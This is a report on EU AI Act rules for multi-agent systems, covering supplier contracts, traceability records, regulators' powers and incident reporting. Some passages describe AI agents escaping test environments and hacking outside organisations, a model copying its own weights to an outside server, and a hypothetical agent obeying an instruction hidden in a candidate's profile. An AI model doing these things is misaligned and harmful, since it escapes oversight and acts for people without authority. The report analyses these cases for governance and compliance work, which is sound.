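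If they count as four systems, the existing duties cover part of the problem. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with other systems. The alarm's vendor could therefore build in a check that warns staff when the mix of incoming risk classes changes. The vendor of the risk score has to analyse interactions with other systems where relevant, but may not know which systems use its score. The hospital knows all the connections. Because it chose to feed the score into the alarm, it arguably controls that input and has to make sure the score is suitable.

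The hospital would benefit from a register of the connections between systems. Each entry would list the versions of both systems, the range of inputs the receiving system's vendor tested, and the people to notify of a change. Before accepting an update, the hospital could run past cases through all four systems, once with the old scores and once with the new, and compare the alarms. To do this, it needs contracts that require its vendors to provide test copies and advance notice.

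### The written agreement under Article 25(4)

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

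The July 2026 amendments added AI models to the list (AI Act Service Desk). In March, Bertuzzi (2026) had reported that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the cooperation duties to providers of GPAI models (*EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*).

Article 25(4) exempts third parties that make tools, services, processes or components, other than GPAI models, publicly available under a free and open-source licence. The developer of an open-source GPAI model may therefore be exempt from giving customers the Annex XII information but still fall under Article 25(4). It is hard to see how such a developer could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads the model.

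Free web services are not exempt either, because they are rarely open source. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of an agent that calls online services while it works. A search engine's operator may not know that a high-risk agent is using the service, and the agent's provider can hardly negotiate a contract for a connection that arises only when the agent calls the service.

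Schnurr would therefore apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. He would also let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had marketed their product for such uses or knowingly accepted them. Otherwise, Schnurr argues, rules designed for high-risk systems would extend to ordinary digital services.

Article 25(4) contains neither limit. Article 25(2), on the earlier provider's duty to help a new one, lets a company opt out by excluding high-risk uses. This suggests that legislators could have added the same option to Article 25(4) if they had wanted it. The direct-contract limit is easier to defend, because nobody can make a written agreement with an unknown company. If a supplier excludes high-risk uses, a provider should take that as a warning that it may get no help, and choose another supplier before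 building on the product.

The article also leaves unclear how information should reach the provider from suppliers further up the chain, since it refers only to agreements between the provider and each supplier. Schnurr prefers that each company obtain information from its own suppliers and pass it on, because the provider may not know every supplier. This is more practical, but a company in the middle can delay or shorten what it passes on. The provider's contract should therefore require its direct supplier to name the important upstream suppliers and forward their change and incident notices in full.

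A supplier only has to share information that the provider needs to meet a specific duty. Schnurr suggests that the provider may ask for more if the component strongly influences the system's risks. The Utrecht company has a good reason to ask how a screening model's errors differ between groups of applicants, but probably not to ask for the source code of a calendar tool. Recital 88 also protects suppliers' trade secrets.

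### What the contract should secure

The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. Schnurr proposes that contracts separate information the supplier sends unprompted from information the customer has to request. The supplier would send notice of updates unprompted, because a customer cannot ask about an update it has never heard of. The customer would request what it needs to investigate a complaint, since the supplier cannot guess what that is. The table applies this idea to five subjects. Its time limits are suggestions, because Article 25(4) sets none.

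| Subject | What to agree | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Which events the supplier records, how long it keeps them, and export within five working days | Customer |
| Change notices | 30 days' notice, the new version number, and access to the old version during retesting | Supplier |
| Test data | Results for each version, test methods, known causes of failure, and sample cases or a test account | Supplier at each release, customer for specific questions |
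| Audit rights | Checks by an independent auditor who may see confidential records but reports only the conclusions | Customer |
| Incident notice | Notice within 24 hours, including of incidents at other customers caused by the same component | Whoever discovers the incident |

Logs need special attention if a component runs on the supplier's servers. Schnurr notes that a provider using a component through an API typically cannot see the supplier's logs.

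An independent auditor is useful when a supplier considers its security weaknesses or data sources too sensitive to share. Schnurr also suggests giving such information to an authority instead, but notes that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this. Informing an authority may therefore not fulfil the supplier's duty to the provider.

The contract should also specify what happens if the supplier cannot provide the information. A small company may have little bargaining power with a large model developer, and voluntary cooperation may break down after an incident, when both sides worry about liability. The right to leave the contract without penalty, with enough time to move to another model, may be easier to obtain than unlimited audit rights.

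### Three agents, two suppliers and one model

Suppose the hospital uses three agents for recruitment. A company in Lyon supplies the sourcing agent, which collects and summarises candidates' profiles from job boards. The Utrecht company supplies a screening agent, which ranks candidates, and a messaging agent, which writes to them. All three run on the Californian developer's model. The hospital has connected them so that the screening agent requests profiles from the sourcing agent and gives the messaging agent its tasks.

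If each company keeps only its usual records, the evidence might look like this:

| Record | Who holds it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original profile and its summary | Lyon company | The hospital's number for the candidate |
| Ranking, reasons and version of the screening agent | Utrecht company | The version of the sourcing agent that wrote the summary |
| Rejection email and time of sending | Utrecht company | A reference to the recruiter's approval |
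| Requests to the model | Californian developer | The candidate and the agent each request concerned |
| Recruiter's approval | Hospital | The profile summary the recruiter saw |
| Agents' permissions | Hospital | The task for which the agent used each permission |
| Test of all three agents together | Nobody | The whole record |

Each record may satisfy its holder's own duties. But following a candidate through the process requires matching names and times by hand, which is slow and unreliable when two candidates share a name.

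The hospital is in the best position to close these gaps because it has contracts with both suppliers. The Lyon and Utrecht companies may have no contract with each other, in which case Article 25(4), as Schnurr reads it, would not oblige either to help the other.

If the three agents are one system and the hospital is its provider, Article 25(4) requires both suppliers to make a written agreement with the hospital. If the hospital is only a deployer, the article gives it no right to one, although it needs the same information to investigate a complaint. The hospital should negotiate the terms before it buys the agents, whichever role it expects to have.

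### Tracing one rejection

In March 2028, a nurse with 12 years' experience applies through a job board for a post that requires three. The sourcing agent's summary wrongly gives her two years. The screening agent applies the three-year rule and proposes a rejection, a recruiter approves it, and the messaging agent sends the email. When the nurse complains, the Utrecht company's log shows that the screening agent applied the rule correctly, and the mistake is visible only in the Lyon company's records.

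In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) offer a way to connect these records. They argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. Their review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three.

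They analyse the moment when an agent uses a tool, such as an email server, and describe it with seven elements. For the nurse's rejection, these might be:

| Element | Entry | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of authority | Recruiter 7, hospital, screening agent, messaging agent | Hospital and Utrecht company |
| Action | Send an email | Utrecht company |
| Target | The nurse's email address | Utrecht company |
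| Content | The text of the rejection | Utrecht company |
| Limits of the authority | One rejection for vacancy 22, after approval | Hospital |
| Time and session | 11:04:08, case 22-417 | Utrecht company |
| Origin of the information | "Two years' experience", from the sourcing agent's summary | Lyon company |

The records need a shared identifier. The hospital can give each application a random case number, which every agent copies into its log and passes on unchanged. Each record also needs a number for its own action and the number of the action that caused it. The email's record would then refer to the recruiter's approval, the approval to the proposed rejection, and the proposal to the profile summary. If the screening agent combined two summaries, its record would have to refer to both.

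If one number is missing, a rejection may not be fully traceable. Suppose each of the three handovers (sourcing to screening, screening to the recruiter, and the recruiter to messaging) preserves the numbers 99% of the time, and failures are independent. About 97% of rejections will then be fully traceable, so with 5,000 rejections a year, the hospital could not fully trace about 150. It can detect the problem early by sending fictional applications through all three agents and asking someone who did not build the connection to reconstruct what happened.

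Surapani and colleagues trace authority separately from information, because knowing where information came from does not show whether an agent was allowed to act. Authority starts with a person and should normally narrow at each step. The recruiter may contact any candidate for vacancy 22, but the messaging agent needs permission only to send one approved email to one candidate.

Suppose instead that the messaging agent has permanent access to the hospital's mail server, and obeys an instruction hidden in a candidate's profile to tell the other candidates that the vacancy has closed. A log of permissions would look normal, but tracing the path of information would show that the instruction came from a candidate, who had no authority to give it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, because a program uses its legitimate access for someone who has no right to the result.

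Clock differences can make the order of events uncertain. Suppose the hospital's log records the recruiter's approval at 11:04:03, and the Utrecht company's log records the email at 11:04:08. If each clock may be wrong by up to five seconds, the order is certain only when the recorded times are more than ten seconds apart. These are five seconds apart, so the email could have gone out before the approval. The Californian developer may also record times in another time zone.

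The companies should synchronise their clocks, use a common time zone and record the remaining error. A random approval number, which the hospital's software creates only when the recruiter approves the email, is better proof of the order of events. If the mail server sends the email only when the messaging agent includes this number, the approval must have come first, whatever the clocks show.

These links would let the hospital tell the nurse where the mistake entered the process. They would not settle who is legally responsible for it. The Lyon company's agent wrote the wrong summary, but the Utrecht company's agent relied on it without checking the original profile, and the recruiter approved the result. Good records would not have stopped the email either. According to Surapani and colleagues, the two main gaps in current technology are enforcing limits while agents work and restricting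 the combined effects of individually permitted actions.

### Does the Act fit agents?

The European Commission's help desk says the Act's existing definitions cover agents. The draft classification guidelines likewise apply existing rules to connected agents instead of proposing new ones. One advantage is that companies do not need to wait for another law.

*Regulating AI Agents* accepts that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but argues that its duties suit them poorly. One of the paper's main objections is the "many hands" problem, in which so many organisations contribute to an outcome that responsibility becomes fragmented. The Act relies on each provider to tell the next company what it knows, but this does not reveal risks that none of the companies has observed. A model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools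 in a particular setting.

The paper's account of Anthropic's office shop shows why the setting matters. Anthropic let an agent run a small vending business and later added a second agent as "CEO". The second agent, along with better models and tools, substantially improved results in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. This is one anecdote about 2025 models, but a hospital likewise has reason not to rely on tests of connected agents that a supplier ran in another workplace.

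Nugteren reaches a similar conclusion in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Canadian institute Mila. Nugteren argues that the Act assumes each provider can assess the risks within its own control, and that this assumption no longer holds when agents from different companies interact.

The brief cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which two language models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, compared with under 3% when used separately. Nugteren attributes the failure entirely to the interaction. However, the study examined how adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models, so it does not measure how often cooperating agents cause harm by accident.

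Nugteren reports that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 whether AI could identify which agent, and which step, had caused a group's task to fail. The best method chose the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of them. Newer models may do better, but the results suggest that complete logs alone will not always be enough to identify the agent at fault.

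The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, argues that agents' autonomy, use of tools and coordination may justify an update to Annex III. *Regulating AI Agents* has three authors, two of whom work there, so the two sources are not independent. Yousefi and colleagues go further and propose that a high degree of autonomy should make any agent high-risk, whatever its use. Nugteren supports considering such a threshold, but would also weigh whether the agent starts tasks without being asked and how sensitive its tools are.

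| Proposal | Reason for it | Reply or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Treat highly autonomous agents as high-risk | Agents can cause serious harm outside the listed uses | Article 7 lets the Commission add uses only within Annex III's eight areas, so a threshold for all areas would need new legislation |
| Test agents with other agents where such use is foreseeable | Tests of a single agent miss harmful interactions | Nobody can test every combination, so Nugteren suggests scenarios such as conflicting instructions |
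| Document how an agent interacts with others, and disclose missing tests | Customers need to know what they have to test themselves | Cheap to do, but adds no test results |
| Give agents identifiers that others can verify | Investigators need to know which agents took part | The technology is at an early stage, so Nugteren wants pilots before binding rules |
| Coordinate investigations across providers | Each provider sees only its own logs | Companies would have to share confidential information |
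| Tell people when several agents shaped an output | One interface can hide many agents | The Commission's final transparency guidelines partly do this for the person instructing the agent |

Nugteren welcomes the Commission's one-system rule but points out that it does not cover separately controlled agents with no joint high-risk purpose. Suppose many hospitals' purchasing agents detect a small delay in glove deliveries and all order extra stock. Suppliers' agents respond by raising prices, which prompts more orders. Each agent works as designed and none has a use listed in Annex III, but together they create a shortage.

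Something similar happened in the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and temporarily reduced the value of shares by almost $1 trillion within minutes. Nugteren accepts that competition law or rules for particular sectors may be better suited to some of these risks than the AI Act.

The critics' case is strongest for agents that meet without prior agreement. The three recruitment agents have a common customer, which can demand shared case numbers, change notices and joint tests before it connects them. The existing rules leave the hospital's role unclear, but contracts can supply most of the missing evidence. The purchasing agents have no common customer, and no contract requires their owners to keep compatible records.

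The think tank CERRE (2025), which published Schnurr's papers, takes a position between the two sides. It concludes that agentic AI does not fit neatly into either the high-risk category or the rules on GPAI models, and calls for more cooperation and information sharing after sale. Schnurr mostly asks for guidance on the existing rules, including on who is responsible when a high-risk use arises only from how several systems work together.

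The European Commission wrote in May 2026 that it was preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain under Article 25, but it does not appear to have published them by early December. The guidelines could clarify whether the hospital is the provider of its three connected agents. Until then, the hospital and its suppliers can state in their contracts who will assess the combination and keep the joint file, but what they agree will not bind an authority.

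## How do regulators obtain and check the evidence?

A contract between companies does not limit what an authority may demand from either of them. The AI Office supervises GPAI models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. A problem with the Utrecht company's recruitment agent could involve both, because the agent runs on another company's model.

### Who may ask whom for what

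| Who asks | Whom | For what |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Model provider | Technical documentation, further information and access to the model |
| AI Office | Provider of an AI system under its supervision | Documents, data, explanations, and access to the system and business premises |
| National authority | Provider of a high-risk system | Technical documentation, data sets, logs the provider controls and, as a last resort, source code |
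| Public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body | National market surveillance authority | Records the body needs for its own work, which the authority may first have to get from the provider or deployer |

The AI Office's powers over model providers increase in steps. Under Article 91, it can request documentation and other information. If the answers are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate systemic risks, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

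Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an evaluation can include access to source code, model weights and everything the provider's own employees can use. The European Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes with evidence. A provider that waits until then to look for its test results will probably run out of time.

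National authorities can demand source code only if they need it to assess a high-risk system's conformity, and only after other tests and documents have proved insufficient. Even then, they may learn little about an agent from its code, because its behaviour depends largely on the model, prompts and permissions. If an authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The Dutch authority could therefore see information that the Californian developer refused to give the Utrecht company.

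### The AI Office as supervisor of AI systems

The European Union's amending Regulation of July 2026 made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying GPAI model or belongs to the same group of companies as the developer. But national authorities remain responsible for such systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office also supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

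If the Californian developer sold its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would supervise that agent. The Dutch authority supervises the Utrecht company's agent because another company developed the model. The hospital stays under national supervision whichever agent it buys.

The AI Office can send the provider of such a system either a simple request, which the provider may decline to answer, or a binding decision. A misleading answer to either can lead to a fine. The Office can also enter business premises in the Union, copy records and question staff. It can order a company to retain data and documents, so the company needs a way to stop routinely deleting logs as soon as an order arrives.

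The Commission is still preparing detailed rules for these proceedings. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute supports the draft's rules on access to the file and limitation periods, but asks for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information.

### Fines

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
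| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties concerning AI systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breach by a model provider, including a refused or misleading answer | €15 million or 3% |

The maximum fine is normally the higher of the two figures, but for AI systems, the lower figure applies to SMEs. The amendments extended this relief to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. If the Utrecht company is an SME with a turnover of €20 million, it could be fined up to €200,000 for a misleading answer about its agent. A model developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for a misleading answer about its model. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a model provider's refusal to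 answer is itself punishable. Admitting that a test never took place is much safer than reconstructing its results from memory.

The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on companies whose systems it supervises, for example to make them answer a binding request. The wording of the limit is unclear, but the most sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion could then owe €500,000 a day.

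### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Article 91 makes no exception for simple requests, so providers would be unwise to treat them as optional.

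Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Executive Vice-President Virkkunen described three topics in October: security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked into outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin writes. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as the first test of the Act's enforcement.

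In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details. According to Uuk's summary, it wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been, and where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggested

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

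### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the incidents. Article 2(1), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, gives this argument some support. It applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", and a company that is still testing a model has not placed it on the market.

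The people who spoke to Bloomberg, by contrast, think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The lawyers can reply that this duty begins only when a company becomes the model's provider, and that a general duty does not override an explicit exclusion.

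The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this probably does not settle the dispute. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an agent that escapes by accident hardly fits that definition, even if it attacks a real company.

The answer may therefore differ between models. If a model was already on sale in the EU when the test took place, the exclusion does not apply, because it covers only what happens before a model goes on sale there. For an unreleased model, the lawyers have the better argument on the wording. Even then, the Commission could ask whether the company used what it learned to reassess the models it does sell. The dispute also matters to other developers, since Google reported a similar incident in September (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

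Another difficulty is that OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August. The Commission could more easily defend a fine for a failure that continued after that date, or for a misleading answer to one of its requests.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the Office instead. For recruitment agents, the duty starts in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

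Providers of systemic-risk models already have to report serious incidents under Article 55, and the GPAI Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories.

| Incident | High-risk system (Article 73) | Systemic-risk model (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server | No separate category | 5 days |
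| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

These are the latest permitted dates. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

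The time limit runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Suppose the hospital discovers on 1 March that the agent has discriminated against older applicants, but tells the Utrecht company only on 10 March. If the time limit runs from the hospital's discovery, the company has only six days left to report, until 16 March. A supply contract that required the hospital to notify the company within 24 hours would prevent most of this delay.

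The Commission has issued draft guidance on Article 73 with a reporting template. Systemic-risk models have a separate template. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists causality and the moment of awareness among its topics.

### How to show that an agent caused an incident

The Act's definition covers incidents that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to. A recruiter's approval of a discriminatory rejection therefore does not necessarily break the causal link, particularly if the recruiter relied on the agent's ranking.

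Logs show what the agent did before the rejection, but not whether the applicant's age affected the result. The provider can test this by rerunning the application with only her date of birth changed. Suppose the agent proposes rejection in 80 of 100 runs with her real date of birth, but in only 20 of 100 when the date makes her 25 years younger. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so a causal link is at least reasonably likely. The provider should then report the incident, even if it doesn't yet understand why the model reacts to age.

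The replay is convincing only if it uses the same model version, prompts, tools and memory as the original decision. Changing only the date of birth may not be enough, because the agent could infer her age from her graduation year. The company should therefore run a second test in which every date in the CV fits the younger age.

Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider should save the agent's state first and experiment on a copy. If the agent is still causing harm, the provider can switch it off without deleting its memory or changing its prompts.

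When several agents took part, the same method can help locate the fault. The investigator replaces one agent's output with a correct version and checks whether the harmful result disappears. If correcting either of two outputs would have prevented the harm, the report should name both agents.

### Can the authorities check what they receive?

According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the Commission unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. That is fewer than two people for each of the 21 companies on the Commission's September list of GPAI Code signatories, some of which offer several models. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have worked for a provider in the past 12 months, as many people with the right skills probably have.

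The amending Regulation provides for the AI Office to have adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure, but does not specify a number of staff. Member states had to designate national authorities by August 2025, but delays in setting them up were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Because of these delays, some companies may have little contact with their national authority before the rules start to apply.

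In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results.

The criticism fairly describes how the system usually works. A provider calculates its own training computation, writes its own Model Report and decides which incidents to report. The Commission has the legal power to check, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. However, testing a finished model can reveal a false claim about its abilities more easily than one about its training computation. To check the computation, the Office would need the provider's internal records and people who can interpret them.

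### If a supplier is under investigation

An investigation does not establish that the supplier broke the law, and the Act does not require customers to stop using its models. Customers must still meet all their own duties. If the European Commission investigated the Californian developer, the Utrecht company's main practical risk would be suddenly losing the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The company would then need the alternative model it has tested.

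A less drastic outcome could also affect the agent. The developer might promise the Commission stricter safeguards, and these could make the model refuse tasks it used to complete. The company would have to repeat its tests and decide whether the change was a substantial modification.

The company should ask the developer which model versions the investigation concerns, whether the documentation it supplied is still correct and whether any changes are planned. The developer may refuse to discuss the proceedings, and customers have no general right to see the Commission's file. But a customer whose complaint led to the proceedings has the right to comment before the Commission closes them without a fine.

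Whatever the developer replies, the company should compare the incident with its own use of the model. An escape by an agent that could run code and reach the internet has little relevance to an agent that can only read applications and propose interview times, but much more to a coding agent with access to production servers. The company should add this comparison to its risk file, along with the date it learned of the incident and any permissions it removed as a result.
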